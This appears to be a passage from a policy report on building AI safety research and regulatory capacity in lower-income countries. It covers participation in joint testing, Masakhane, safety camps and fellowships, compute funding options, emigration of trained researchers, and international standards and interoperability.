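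Adan and colleagues recommend roughly the following arrangement. Each participant would lead at least one category of harm, including its scoring, and receive models and compute directly. The terms would be in writing and last several years, and participants could publish separately and keep using the datasets and tools. If the network adopted these rules for some institutes before others, it could compare how many confirmed failures each group found for the same money and how many of those the developers fixed.

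### The paradox of participation

In *At the Tensions of South and North*, Png (2022) uses the term "paradox of participation" for cases where people take part in something without gaining power over it. The idea draws on earlier criticism of international development projects. Frances Cleaver, a development researcher, wrote in 1999 that there was little evidence that participation had materially improved the lives of the most vulnerable people in the long run. Png applies the idea to AI governance, where an international body may invite people from poorer regions in fair numbers while the same governments and companies continue to set the agenda, allocate the money and make the decisions.

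Png treats inclusion as a first step and argues for co-governance, in which new participants help define their own roles. People can also use the law to influence a system, without its developers inviting them to take part in an evaluation. In one of the paper's examples, the Nubian Rights Forum and the Kenya Human Rights Commission challenged Kenya's national digital identity system in court, arguing that it violated rights to privacy, equality and non-discrimination.

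The paradox can occur, but Png does not measure how often it does. More recent complaints are similar. In TEDIC's *Towards Building AI Governance from a Global South Perspective*, the organisers of a series of events on AI governance describe civil society's participation in official processes, including AI summits, as "largely symbolic". This is evidence of dissatisfaction among people who follow the summits closely, but the paper does not examine how the summits reached their decisions.

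Kenya's experience in the joint tests is consistent with the paradox, since its institute did more work without gaining control over the framework. But the institute may also have been in the early stages of ordinary progress. It moved from judging answers to designing tasks in about five months, and might have run models in a third test. Adan and colleagues found no later published exercise that would settle the question.

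### Masakhane as a counterexample

People who believe that participation can bring real control often point to Masakhane, a community that began in 2019 at the Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine-learning conference. Its founding paper, *Masakhane* (2020), lists its aims as building a community of African language researchers, creating data and tools for them, and learning how to organise research across a continent. In 2018, the year before Masakhane began, only five of the 2,695 affiliations listed at five major language-technology conferences were African.

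*Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues, 2020) describes a research community that anyone could join without qualifications. Members voted on meeting agendas. Someone who joined to translate school materials could learn to train a model, with help from tutorials and a mentor. Within about a year, the community had over 400 participants from at least 20 countries. They produced translation benchmarks for more than 30 African languages, and speakers judged translations in about a third of those languages.

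Masakhane differs from the paradox because its members chose the research questions as well as supplying translations. *Designing Language Technologies for Social Good* (2021) calls Masakhane's success "unparalleled" and emphasises that its technologists also use what they build. But the paper recommends that researchers talk more with language communities before setting their goals, since programmers who speak a language may want different things from other speakers.

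Masakhane is weaker evidence that local control produces better results. Nekoto and colleagues did not have earlier systems for all of these languages to compare theirs with. In a voluntary survey, 86.5% of respondents said the community had helped them find mentors or collaborators, but people who had drifted away were probably less likely to answer. The project was also about translation, so its success does not show that the same approach would find dangerous behaviour in a chatbot.

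Members did not control the infrastructure either. They trained their models on Google's free Colab service, as did most of the Zindi members in Tsado and Lee's sample. *Power to the People?* (2022) warns that such work may mainly benefit organisations with enough data and compute to exploit it, rather than the people who speak the languages. For example, a company could train a commercial translation system on a dataset that volunteers had made public, without owing them anything.

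Masakhane has since gained some power over funding. In 2026 its offshoot, the Masakhane African Languages Hub, led the LINGUA Africa grant programme with the Gates Foundation, Microsoft and Google's charitable arm. Brittle Paper's *Masakhane Names 26 Grantees for LINGUA Africa* (2026) reports that the Hub selected 26 projects from more than 800 applications. HapaKenya's *Masakhane launches LINGUA Africa to fund African language AI* (2026) reports grants of $50,000 to $250,000, plus up to $400,000 in cloud credits for some projects. An African organisation therefore helps decide which projects get compute, but the credits are for Microsoft's and Google's clouds.

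## Results of training and computing-grant programmes

A programme's outputs are what it delivers, such as trained people or GPU-hours, and its outcomes are the changes it causes, such as new safety research, careers in the field or a developer fixing a model. The 26 projects that the Masakhane Hub chose for LINGUA Africa grants are an output. If researchers on one of those projects found a dangerous failure in a chatbot and the developer fixed it, the fix would be an outcome.

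### Safety camps, hackathons and fellowships

Four recent programmes introduced people in lower-income countries to AI safety research or supported them in doing it.

| Programme | Outputs | Outcomes so far | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condor Camp, South Africa, November 2024 | 24 people attended for a week | Two worked on evaluations for Britain's AI safety institute; six helped to start university safety groups | $61,000 |
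| Hackathon hub in Bogotá, June 2026 | 25 people wrote 11 research reports | Two winning projects and two honourable mentions | $3,430 |
| Hackathon hubs in Mexico, June 2026 | 65 people attended; teams wrote 19 reports | One project continued in a fellowship | About $2,300 |
| Cooperative AI Research Fellowship, Cape Town, 2026 | Ten fellows had three months of mentored research | A deliberation tool, a privacy benchmark and work on cooperation between AI systems | At least $130,000 in early pledges |

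Condor Camp began in Brazil as an introduction to safety careers for university students. Its South African camp cost about $2,540 per participant, according to the organisers' figures in *AI Safety Camp South Africa Condor Camp*, a page on Manifund, a website where donors fund such projects. That figure is based on the stated total of $61,004, but the itemised costs add up to $66,400. If the itemised costs are right, the camp cost about $2,770 per participant.

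The two participants who worked on British evaluations are the best evidence here that training can lead to safety work. If the camp led both of them to that work, the cost was about $30,500 for each. But they did the work through an existing group, AI Safety Cape Town, and might have joined it without the camp.

In surveys before and after the week-long camp, the number of participants who saw a lack of knowledge as a barrier to entering the field fell from 15 to eight. The number worried about funding rose from five to ten, perhaps because they had learned how few paid positions there are.

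The organisers of the Brazilian camps report that 23% of alumni had done some safety research and 4% held positions in the field. Their follow-up surveys had a 70% response rate. If the percentages come from those surveys and none of the non-respondents had done any research, the 23% falls to about 16%. At the latest Brazilian camp, 82% of participants thought they would have been unlikely to achieve similar results without it, though people who have just attended a free camp may not judge this accurately.

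The hackathon was much cheaper. Apart Research, an AI safety organisation, gave teams 48 hours to write a short research report and received 216 reports. It supported 17 local hubs in Latin America, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. In *Running the Bogota hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety*, the hub's organiser reports that most participants there had never done safety research and that the hub's 11 reports cost about $310 each.

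That price leaves out the organiser's unpaid time. If the work took 150 hours and an organiser earned $15 an hour, each report would cost about $515. The organiser considers this time the limiting factor, because 179 people applied and nobody was there to keep them working together afterwards. Employers told MATS Research about a similar shortage of supervisors.

The judges' ranking of all 216 reports is a better basis for comparing the Bogotá hub with hubs elsewhere than its two wins, because Apart Research reserved three of the six winning places for Latin America, two for the Asia-Pacific region and one for Africa. Six of Bogotá's 11 projects were in the top 20%, compared with six of 32 from the five African hubs and four of 35 from the two Indian ones. Bogotá had expert mentors throughout the weekend, and the organiser believes no other hub did. Mentoring is a plausible explanation, but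 the hubs may also have attracted different people.

AI Safety México reports in *Running two AI Safety hackathon hubs in Mexico* that none of its 65 participants had published safety research before. Some chose topics that an English-speaking team would probably not have thought of, including whether regional Mexican slang gets past a model's safeguards. Advocates of wider participation hope for contributions like these. Neither account mentions a developer who changed a model because of a report, so they don't show that safety practice improved.

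The fellowship in Cape Town trained fewer people in more depth. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*, it accepted about one applicant in 100, and an American company, Lambda, provided the GPUs. Mentors came from Google DeepMind, MIT and other institutions. One fellow, Omer Abead, built a benchmark that tests whether AI agents share private information at appropriate times.

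The African programme's ten fellows came from South Africa, Sudan, China, India and Brazil, but also from the high-income countries Singapore, the United States and Switzerland. Counting all ten would therefore overstate how many researchers from lower-income countries the programme supported.

Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship* lists early pledges of $100,000 from the Cooperative AI Foundation and $30,000 from another safety fund, or $13,000 per fellow. AI Safety South Africa, which ran the programme, already had staff and had received $117,000 from the American funder Open Philanthropy for general support and $134,000 from Britain's AI safety institute for research on evaluations.

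### ILINA and the missing counts

ILINA, a Kenyan programme for people from across Africa, combines a seminar on AI and other catastrophic risks with mentored research. In its Manifund funding request, *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*, it planned to pay each junior fellow $12,000. That would be enough to rent about 4,400 H100 GPU-hours at the October 2026 price, or enough for 21 projects like the retraining in the Swahili study. ILINA evidently thinks its fellows need an income more than GPUs.

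The request describes a creditable record of helping Africans into safety work, prestigious fellowships and leading governance organisations. It does not give the number of alumni or the share who reached each of these, so a funder cannot distinguish, for example, three successes out of ten from three out of 100, which would justify very different grants.

ILINA's staff also do research. Its founder, Cecil Abungu, co-wrote *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, which urges people concerned about these countries to use whatever influence they have over how developers build such systems. The paper shows that ILINA has people able to supervise policy research, but it is not a result of the programme's training. ILINA now asks fellows on its governance track for work that African policymakers can use, such as recommendations based on evaluation results. The number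 of recommendations that governments adopt would be a good measure of whether this works.

The University of Cape Town's *Impact & Outcomes* page reports that its AI safety programme has produced more than six publications and trained over 20 researchers from at least seven countries. These are outputs. The page also lists tangible influence on policy in at least two African countries, which would be an outcome. To check that claim, an evaluator would need to know which policies changed and what officials would have done without the programme.

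*Where do AI Safety Fellows go* traces the careers of more than 600 people from nine safety and governance fellowships around the world, including those run by MATS Research and Apart Research. Over 10% went on to another fellowship, which the analyst thought inefficient. The analyst later estimated that about 30 people, or 4.5%, worked for the companies building the most advanced AI in roles outside their safety teams. This is relevant to the dual-use worry that some training meant for safety may end up speeding AI development. The fellowships are not specific to lower-income countries, and career records alone cannot show what the same people would have done without the fellowships.

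### General AI training

Most AI training in lower-income countries is not about safety. The Deep Learning Indaba has brought African machine-learning researchers together since 2017 and supports smaller IndabaX events in dozens of countries. The clearest outcome of these events, as distinct from outputs such as attendance, is Masakhane, which began at the 2019 Indaba.

Masakhane shows how a general event can eventually help safety research, since a safety team could build on the datasets and contacts behind its AfroBench and IrokoBench benchmarks. But one successful community does not show what a typical participant gains, and some of Masakhane's founders would probably have found each other without the event.

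A computational neuroscientist who taught in Malawi in 2025 and in Nigeria in 2025 and 2026 argues that programmes which donate machines and connections are based on a misunderstanding of the problem. In this teacher's experience, early-career researchers lack money, time and awareness of what current tools can do. Many earned less than $200 a month and paid for their own research materials. ILINA's stipend would equal five years' pay at that salary.

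In one workshop, the teacher tried to show students how to train a model that tracks animals in videos, but the model crashed the teacher's own laptop. For the next course, the teacher used an AI model to write a simpler program that ran on the students' computers and answered many of the same questions. Students then learned to request programs for their own experiments.

The crash suggests that hardware was a problem too, at least for the original lesson. The teacher is more convincing in arguing that a good choice of method can sometimes reduce the need for powerful hardware. This would help with many small safety tests, but there is no simple substitute for examining a model's internal activity when the model is too large for the available computer.

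The teacher also found that follow-up mattered. After the course in Malawi, the instructors mentored the most able students for a year, and those students then taught the next course. This outcome is promising, but it comes from a single course, and the evidence is the teacher's own account, without systematic measurement. The teacher also co-founded an organisation that offers this kind of training. The account concerns biology, so any lesson for AI safety is indirect.

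### The Zindi study in Kenya

Zindi, a data-science competition platform, published a study of its Kenyan users in September 2025. According to the launch announcement, *New Zindi Report Launched at UNGA*, about 1,500 of more than 8,000 users, or nearly one in five, had a career shift after joining. KBC's *Kenya marks milestone in AI talent development* gives the period as three years. The announcement's headline describes the result as finding jobs, but a career shift could also mean a promotion or a move between jobs.

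Many young people change jobs within three years without entering data-science competitions. If about 7% of similar Kenyans changed jobs each year, roughly one in five would have done so after three years. To show how much difference Zindi made, the study would need to compare participants with similar Kenyans who did not enter its competitions.

The differences between users are also hard to interpret. Active users were four times as likely to get a job, but a motivated or skilled person is more likely both to enter competitions and to impress an employer. Someone looking for work may also have more time to compete than someone who has stopped looking.

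The most striking difference is that more than 80% of users with complete profiles advanced in their careers, compared with only 3% of those with incomplete ones. For both figures to fit the overall result, about a fifth of users must have had complete profiles:

(20% × 80%) + (80% × 3%) = 18.4%

On these figures, nearly nine in ten of the recorded career shifts belong to the fifth of users who filled in their profiles. A completed profile may help someone get noticed by employers. The analysts may also have learned about career changes from the profiles, and so missed people who got a job but never updated theirs. The true share of users who changed careers could then be well above one in five, even if Zindi caused few of the changes.

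Zindi carried out the study with Kenya's presidency, the data consultancy Dalberg Data Insights and ICAIRE, a Saudi-based centre for AI ethics. The announcement does not name a funder or explain how the analysts chose the 8,000 users and followed their careers. Zindi and the Kenyan government both have an obvious interest in the result. *Africa enters age of intelligence with an advantage* (Khosa, 2025) reports that the government's technology envoy wrote the foreword.

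None of the published findings is about safety. The 1,500 people might include someone who tests medical chatbots in Swahili, but they might also include people who predict customers' spending for a bank. The study is best read as weak evidence that AI practice helps with employment in general.

### What a comparison group would add

None of the training results above comes from a comparison with similar people who did not take part. Evaluators of other job training have made such comparisons. J-PAL, a research network that studies policies against poverty, describes a job-readiness course that taught people to use the professional networking site LinkedIn. The share of people with an account was 48% in the comparison group and 79% among trainees, so the course raised it by 31 percentage points. An evaluator who looked only at trainees could have credited the course with all 79 points.

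Safety fellowships with many applicants could do something similar. The Cape Town programme accepted about 1 in 100 applicants, so its organisers could choose 20 equally promising finalists and draw lots for the ten places. This would be fair to the finalists, and those who won places would start with about the same skills and motivation as those who did not.

One year's fellows and unsuccessful finalists would be too few to compare reliably. Suppose that 40% of the fellows and 15% of the finalists were doing safety research two years later. With ten people in each group, that would be about four fellows and one or two finalists, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Five years of the programme would give 50 people in each group, and the same percentages would mean about 20 fellows and seven or eight finalists, which would be unlikely to be due to chance. The organisers would also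 have to keep in touch with the finalists they rejected.

The same design would work for computing grants. Applicants with good projects could receive GPU-hours, their value in cash, or nothing, and a reviewer who did not know which each applicant had received could judge their later research. Comparing GPU-hours with cash would be especially useful because it would show whether compute was what applicants needed.

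### Cloud credits or installed machines

Donors can provide compute by paying for cloud credits or installing GPUs in the country. Tsado and Lee favour installing GPUs. They put the cost of cloud credits for ten start-ups over two years at $1 million, but the figure should be $1.2 million. They say $1 million spent on installed GPUs would support 50% more start-ups, with twice the daily use, for at least five years.

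By these figures, installed machines would provide 7.5 times as much computing (1.5 × 2 × 2.5). Correcting the cost of the credits raises this to nine times. But Tsado and Lee do not break down the cost of the machines.

The advantage is much smaller in a rough budget at 2026 prices. The hardware price below is close to Malagon and colleagues' estimate for Brazil and Mexico, and the other figures are illustrative.

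| Item | Cost over five years |
|---|---|
| 16 H100s with servers, at $40,000 per GPU | $640,000 |
| Electricity and cooling, at 1.5 kilowatts per GPU and 15 cents per kilowatt-hour | $158,000 |
| Two administrators, at $15,000 a year each | $150,000 |
| Repairs, backup power and internet | $52,000 |
| Total | $1,000,000 |

Running continuously for five years, these GPUs would supply about 701,000 GPU-hours. The same money would rent 365,000 GPU-hours at $2.74 each. Installed machines would therefore provide nearly twice as much computing if they were always in use, and less if they were sometimes idle.

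| Share of time in use | GPU-hours over five years | Cost per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 701,000 | $1.43 |
| 80% | 561,000 | $1.78 |
| 52% | 364,000 | $2.74 |
| 30% | 210,000 | $4.76 |

In this example, installed machines are cheaper if people use them more than about half the time. A busy shared centre might use them that much, but a university with four AI researchers probably would not, particularly if blackouts or slow repairs kept the machines off. Idle GPUs use less electricity, but most of the budget goes on hardware and staff.

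Rental prices may also fall over five years. If they averaged $1.37 an hour, $1 million would rent 730,000 GPU-hours, more than the 16 installed GPUs could supply even if they ran constantly. A donor who buys credits a year at a time can also benefit from lower prices and newer chips, instead of being limited to machines bought in 2026.

Credits have their own problems. Tsado and Lee write that African users often wait for GPUs until users elsewhere stop work, that earlier American programmes gave credits to people who did not use them, and that the best researchers use theirs up within months. Credits also do not teach anyone to run a computing centre. These are good reasons to improve how donors distribute credits, and perhaps to install machines where demand is steady or researchers cannot rent them from abroad.

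Tsado and Lee also propose spending $15 million on GPUs in several African regions to serve about 100 start-ups or research teams. That is about $150,000 each, more than twice the $67,000 in their smaller example, and they do not explain the difference. A funder should ask for the full budget before choosing either option.

### Announced computing and computing in use

Public announcements about compute report different kinds of figures, including money, planned GPUs, estimated demand and the number of people helped. None of the figures below measures how many GPU-hours researchers used.

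| Scheme | Headline figure | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| India's subsidised GPUs | About 38,000 GPUs | Capacity on offer |
| Cassava's African data centres | Up to 12,000 GPUs | Planned capacity |
| UNDP-led compute coalition | 7 million GPU-hours; $150 million | Estimated demand; proposed investment |
| African Development Bank and UNDP initiative | $10 billion | Money for AI adoption in general |
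| US national AI research pilot | About 900 teams and educators | Recipients |

India's scheme is the largest of these in a lower-income country. In late 2025 the Indian government put the average subsidised price at about 65 rupees, or roughly 75 cents, per GPU-hour. At that price, the 200 hours of retraining in the Swahili study would cost about $150 instead of $548, although the average covers several types of chip. The saving could make a real difference to an Indian university. Running year-round, 38,000 GPUs would supply about 333 million GPU-hours. The benefit to safety depends on how many of those hours go to safety researchers rather than to companies building commercial products.

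The GSMA (2025), the trade association of mobile-phone operators, announced a joint effort to build African language models, with Cassava as one of the partners. The association's terms of reference, GSMA (2025), describe a 12-month pilot to plan, prepare and carry out packages of work. In March 2026, Tech-ish's *GSMA launches Swahili AI reasoning model at MWC 2026* (2026) reported that Cassava and the chip company AMD would help provide compute for researchers. Cassava's partnership is a commitment to help, and measuring how much help researchers got would require a record of GPU-hours by user.

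The AI Hub for Sustainable Development, which the UNDP leads with Italy, also serves mainly to bring partners together. Its founders planned to work on data, skills, affordable low-carbon computing and government policy. Tsado and Lee hoped it would attract finance for installed GPUs.

In October 2026 the UNDP and the GSMA signed a further partnership. Its stated priority is compute access, according to Whitehead's *UNDP and GSMA Partner on African AI* (2026). The partners also want to turn early projects into services that make money, according to Telecompaper's *UNDP and GSMA partner to foster African AI innovation*. This aim may suit translation software, but reporting that a chatbot gives dangerous answers in Twi is unlikely to earn much, so safety researchers might need a separate share of the compute. The partnership is two months old, and it is too early to judge it by its results.

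Later that month, the African Development Bank and the UNDP announced that their $10 billion initiative to speed up the use of AI across Africa had reached its deployment phase, according to Tanner's *AfDB and UNDP start deploying US$10b AI initiative for Africa*. This does not mean that $10 billion worth of computers are running.

Funders could make these claims easier to check by requiring regular reports. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) recommends tying funding and its renewal to periodic reporting on outcomes. The proposal concerns openly shared AI systems, but it would also suit computing-grant programmes. A useful report would give the GPU-hours available and used each month, the waiting time, the number of users new to AI research, and what users published or fixed.

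### Who gets shared computing

The American experience illustrates the risk that even a heavily used public computer can mostly serve people who already have good equipment. Allen and Taufer (2026) report in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* that the pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which gives American researchers compute and other tools, reached about 900 research teams and educators in all 50 states in its first two and a half years.

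However, people at the most research-active universities made up 71% of users of the country's shared research computers between 2014 and 2023, and used about three-quarters of the computing time. Nearly all of this period came before the AI pilot, so the figures do not show whether the pilot followed the same pattern.

The average user at one of these universities got only about 20% more time than the average user elsewhere, so the concentration came mostly from these universities having more users. They also employ many of the country's researchers, so a fair allocation would still have given them a large share. How much of the 71% reflects an unfair advantage is unclear without knowing how many people elsewhere needed compute.

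Well-funded universities are likely to have some advantage in applying for grants. Allen and Taufer point out that applying for research funding takes time, and that these universities have staff who help write proposals. Strong universities can then use each award to compete for the next one. In India or Kenya, a scheme that rewarded the best-written applications could similarly favour a few universities in the largest cities.

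Small grants with a short application form would help first-time applicants. The main American programme for shared research computers already offers small, quickly approved allocations for first projects. A scheme in a lower-income country could reserve part of its compute for first-time applicants and pay someone to help them use it. This would be somewhat less efficient, since experienced teams would probably waste fewer hours. But a first grant to a team that has never had a GPU may add more than a fifth grant to a strong laboratory.

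American public compute does little for researchers in lower-income countries, since the AI pilot is for people based in the United States.

### Trained people who move abroad

None of the training results above includes how many participants later moved abroad. This is a serious omission for programmes that aim to build local expertise, because a country can train safety researchers and still have hardly any if most of them leave.

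Where the jobs are gives people a reason to leave. GSMA's *Talent Landscape Mapping & Pathways for the African AI/LLM Language Models Initiative* (2026) compares online job advertisements with software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code:

| Region | Share of African AI job advertisements |
|---|---|
| North Africa | 37% |
| West Africa | 21% |
| Southern Africa | 20% |
| East Africa | 16% |

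West Africa had more than 53% of over 27,000 AI projects but only 21% of the job advertisements. Many of its programmers may therefore have to move, work remotely or take a job outside AI. The figures are only a rough guide, because one person can publish many projects and employers do not advertise every job online. They also exclude people who have already moved.

The same comparison found a shortage of people who can evaluate AI models, a skill needed for safety work. It recommends policies to retain skilled people and to help them move between countries. Training more evaluators would help only if there were paid evaluation work for them.

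Whether emigration is a loss depends on the programme's aim. A Kenyan researcher who joins a safety team in London may have better equipment, more experienced colleagues and more influence over developers, so the move could well be a gain if the aim is to make widely used models safer. It is more likely to be a loss if Kenya wanted the researcher to advise its regulator or test the AI systems in its hospitals.

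Emigrants can also help people at home. A Colombian research engineer at OpenAI gave the closing talk at the Bogotá hackathon by video link, and mentors in Europe helped the teams online. Mahmoud Bukar Maina, a neuroscientist who trained in Britain, founded a research and training centre in north-eastern Nigeria in 2021, and it now teaches scientists from across the region. Such help may be less common than these cases suggest, because people are more likely to notice an emigrant who founds a centre than one who loses touch.

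The chance of a job abroad may even increase the number of people who train. Suppose that ten people in a country would become safety researchers without a fellowship. A fellowship raises this to 30, partly because some of them hope to work abroad, and 15 then leave, so the country has 15 researchers instead of ten. If the fellowship had attracted only the original ten and helped five of them leave, the country would have had five.

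Good remote jobs would reduce the trade-off. Two participants in the South African Condor Camp worked on evaluations for Britain's institute through a group in Cape Town. A programme that offered its best graduates two years' pay to do this kind of work in their home countries could track how many stayed and what they found.

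## Whether shared skills make national AI rules work together

Some people who train in AI safety and stay in their home countries will later advise or work for regulators. Microsoft expects such skills to make it easier to comply with several countries' AI rules at once. But rules can work together in several ways, and some need far more skill than others.

Countries can adopt identical rules (harmonisation), keep different rules but accept each other's certificates (mutual recognition), or agree on a common test and each apply their own law to the results. *Interoperability in AI Safety Governance* (Chin, Raho and colleagues, 2026), a report for the United Nations University, places legal interoperability on a spectrum between fragmentation and harmonisation. Too much harmonisation can limit a country's flexibility, and a country that accepts another's rules as good enough gives up some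 of its independence.

### One chatbot in three countries

Suppose Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda each require a chatbot to refuse a minimum share of dangerous requests in Swahili before schools can use it: 90% in Kenya, 93% in Tanzania and 95% in Uganda. A chatbot that refuses 94% would pass in Kenya and Tanzania but fail in Uganda.

| Arrangement | What the countries share | Result for this chatbot |
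|---|---|---|
| Identical rules | One law with one pass mark, say 93% | Approved in all three |
| Mutual recognition | Acceptance of each other's certificates | Kenya's approval is valid in all three, even though Uganda's own mark is higher |
| Shared test | The requests and the scoring | Approved in Kenya and Tanzania, rejected in Uganda |

Identical rules would not reduce the developer's testing if each country still required its own test. The results could also conflict, because a chatbot that really refuses 94% of dangerous requests would, by chance, score below 93% on about one in eight sets of 600 requests.

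Suppose a test has 600 requests, which take ten minutes each to write. Two reviewers spend two minutes on each answer, the analysis takes 40 hours, and each regulator spends 20 hours checking the report. In the shared version, every country also adds 60 requests of its own, for example about local mobile-money scams.

| Work | Three separate tests | One accepted test |
|---|---|---|
| Writing requests | 300 hours | 130 hours |
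| Reviewing answers | 120 hours | 52 hours |
| Analysis | 120 hours | 40 hours |
| Regulators' checks | 60 hours | 60 hours |
| Total | 600 hours | 282 hours |

The shared test saves 318 hours per chatbot, slightly more than half. If officials needed 1,000 hours to agree on it, the total time saved would exceed that with the fourth chatbot. However, the developers would get most of the savings, while the governments would do the negotiating. This may be one reason companies are keener on interoperability than regulators are.

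### What regulators have to know

Setting a pass mark is mainly a political decision, although the minister should know the margin of error. Writing the local requests takes knowledge of local crime and law, and a contractor can run the chatbot. Checking the report is the step that most needs a technically trained regulator. The regulator has to find out whether the tested version is the one on sale, whether the developer's filters were switched on, and whether people checked the automated judge's verdicts in Kiswahili.

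Mutual recognition needs less of this expertise once it is in place. Uganda could accept Kenyan certificates without employing anyone who understands the test, though it would then have trouble noticing a bad certificate. Copying another country's law takes even less expertise. Countries can therefore have compatible rules without sharing skills. Shared skills matter most where regulators want to use the same evidence but make their own decisions.

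Even then, a regulator that checked 50 chatbots a year at 20 hours a report would need only 1,000 hours, a little over half of one person's working year. It would need hardly any compute unless it reran the tests.

### Four countries with plenty of experts

Chin and colleagues compared China, South Korea, Singapore and the United Kingdom on self-driving vehicles, education and cross-border data flows. Research teams for each country described its laws, standards and ethical guidelines, using a common list of seven features such as each policy's aims and whether it is binding. Chin and colleagues then looked for overlaps and gaps. SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, paid for the work.

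The report identifies several tools, including shared terms, common technical standards, trade agreements, mutual recognition and cooperation between regulators. It calls a tool effective if most of the four countries have adopted it or if it reinforces other tools. It does not measure whether a tool reduced companies' costs or prevented any harm.

Two of the 16 barriers it lists mention some countries' lack of technical capacity or influence. Most of the others are political or legal, such as geopolitical rivalry, the voluntary nature of ethical principles and overlapping work by standards bodies. This gives Microsoft's claim some support, but suggests that a skills shortage is one obstacle among many.

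Self-driving cars are a good test because all four governments have experts in the subject and follow many of the same international vehicle standards. Their rules on who is responsible for a crash still differ:

| Country | Who is liable when the car was driving itself |
|---|---|
| China | The operator, unless the cause was human error or an event beyond anyone's control |
| Singapore | Whoever was negligent, under ordinary common law |
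| South Korea | Mainly the operator, with claims possible against the manufacturer or software company |
| United Kingdom | The company that operates the system or made the vehicle |

More training would probably not remove these differences, because they reflect choices about who should bear a loss. Regulators with the same engineering knowledge can agree on how to test a car's brakes and still disagree about who should be liable if the brakes fail.

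None of the four is a low-income country. China was upper-middle-income at the time of the study and the other three are high-income, so the study cannot show what happens when a regulator has no technical staff. It also did not measure skill or include untrained regulators for comparison. It is better evidence of which legal tools exist than of why countries use them.

### Accepting another country's results

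South Korea is exploring mutual recognition of AI audits and certificates with partner countries, according to Chin and colleagues. Elsewhere they write that countries already use mutual recognition for AI audits, but they name no such agreement in the main report, so "exploring" is probably more accurate.

The closest working example is car regulation. UN regulations cover vehicles' cybersecurity and automated lane-keeping, in which a car steers itself. Under a 1958 UN agreement, a country that applies one of these regulations must accept approvals that other members grant under it. Members include the United Kingdom, South Korea and South Africa, which is an upper-middle-income country. China is not a member. It has aligned several of its own standards with the UN's, but it has no legal duty under the agreement to accept other countries' approvals.

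Lane-keeping systems generally use AI, so governments are already accepting each other's approvals of an AI product. This arrangement would be hard to extend to chatbots, because a lane-keeping system has one job that engineers can specify in detail, while a chatbot can fail in ways that depend on language and local law. The agreement also grew out of trade in cars, decades before anyone was training regulators in AI.

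Singapore has taken a smaller step with what it calls crosswalks, which match the requirements of its AI Verify testing framework with those of an American risk framework and an international standard. A company can then use the same evidence for several purposes, but a crosswalk does not oblige a foreign regulator to accept that evidence.

Joint tests by the International Network go further in sharing a method, but the institutes treated the results as trials, not approvals. Tech Policy Press' *Interoperability in AI Governance* (2024) traces this cooperation to the Seoul Declaration of May 2024, in which ten high-income countries and the European Union called for the institutes' technical work to be compatible. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) suggests that the signatories could develop safety standards, either alone or with China. A small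 group with similar institutions should find it easier to agree, but most lower-income countries would then receive standards they had no part in writing.

### Who writes the technical standards

The main international committee for AI standards is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42), a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission. National standards bodies join either as participants, which vote on drafts, or as observers.

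SC 42's membership has grown quickly. In December 2020, ISO's website listed 31 participating members and 16 observers. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) lists 49 and 26 as of September 2025. It reports that 33% of the members, or about 25 of 75, are from "developing nations", but does not define the term or give the number of these members that can vote. The World Bank counts roughly 130 lower-income economies, so most of them are not members. About 250 people attend each full meeting, half of them online, but the plan does not break attendance down by country.

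Holding a post on the committee is better evidence of influence than being a member. The table draws on the plan and ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024), which record the committee's October decisions.

| Group | Total | From lower-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| Member bodies, 2025 | 75 | About 25 |
| Leadership posts, 2025 | 19 | 2 (China and South Africa) |
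| Reappointments of project editors, 2024 | 27 | 4 (two each for China and India) |

In the table, lower-income countries hold about a third of the memberships but only 11% of the leadership posts and 15% of the posts for project editors, who manage the drafting of a standard.

The pattern is different for new standards. At its October 2024 meeting, the committee agreed to hold a member vote on each of six proposed standards, four of which had an Indian or Chinese editor. The United States objected to all four and the United Kingdom to three, but the votes went ahead. A year later, the committee's list of new work included two of the four subjects: descriptions of machine-learning models and the quality of generative AI's output. A South Korean proposal also drew objections, so the opposition may have had little to do with who made the proposals.

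India and China are large countries with many engineers, so their success is weak evidence of what Malawi could achieve. For the committee's work on data, the Bureau of Indian Standards lists contributors from an accounting firm, a financial company and a technology industry association, along with one independent contributor. A country with few such employers would struggle to send experts, even if it had trained some.

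Regional organisations could speak for smaller countries. ISO lists 29 outside organisations as partners of the committee. Ten are European, including the European Commission and the European Parliament, but neither the African Union nor the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) is on the list. Adding them would widen participation at little expense.

The committee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation manages its AI systems. A later standard sets requirements for the auditors who issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, which should make a certificate from one country easier to trust in another. But a company could have a well-run management system and still offer a chatbot that fails in Kiswahili. The committee is also working on standards for testing AI systems and guidance for designing certification schemes, which are closer to what the three countries in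 the example would need.

### What the Global Index can show

The second edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI, released in July 2026, is the broadest comparison of national AI rules that includes many lower-income countries. Local researchers in 135 countries collected evidence on laws, policies, civil society and wider conditions, covering November 2023 to September 2025. The Global Center on AI Governance, the South African think tank that produces the index, summarises the results in *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*.

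Richer countries have stronger rules on average. Countries in what the index calls the Global North scored 55 out of 100, while those in the Global South scored 27. In the South, 78% of the policies researchers recorded were non-binding, compared with 42% in the North. Between the two editions, the average number of topics with some policy rose from 2.5 to 4.7 in the South and from 8.2 to 11.1 in the North. Coverage grew faster in the South in percentage terms, but the gap widened from 5.7 to 6.4 topics.

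A country's computing power is a poor guide to its score. In the Oxford researchers' 2023 count, China and the United States had the most cloud regions with GPUs, but China scored only 44 and the United States only 53. Brazil, where the best chip for rent was then a V100, scored 63. Kyrgyzstan scored 52, although Lokshin found that it had just five megawatts of data-centre capacity.

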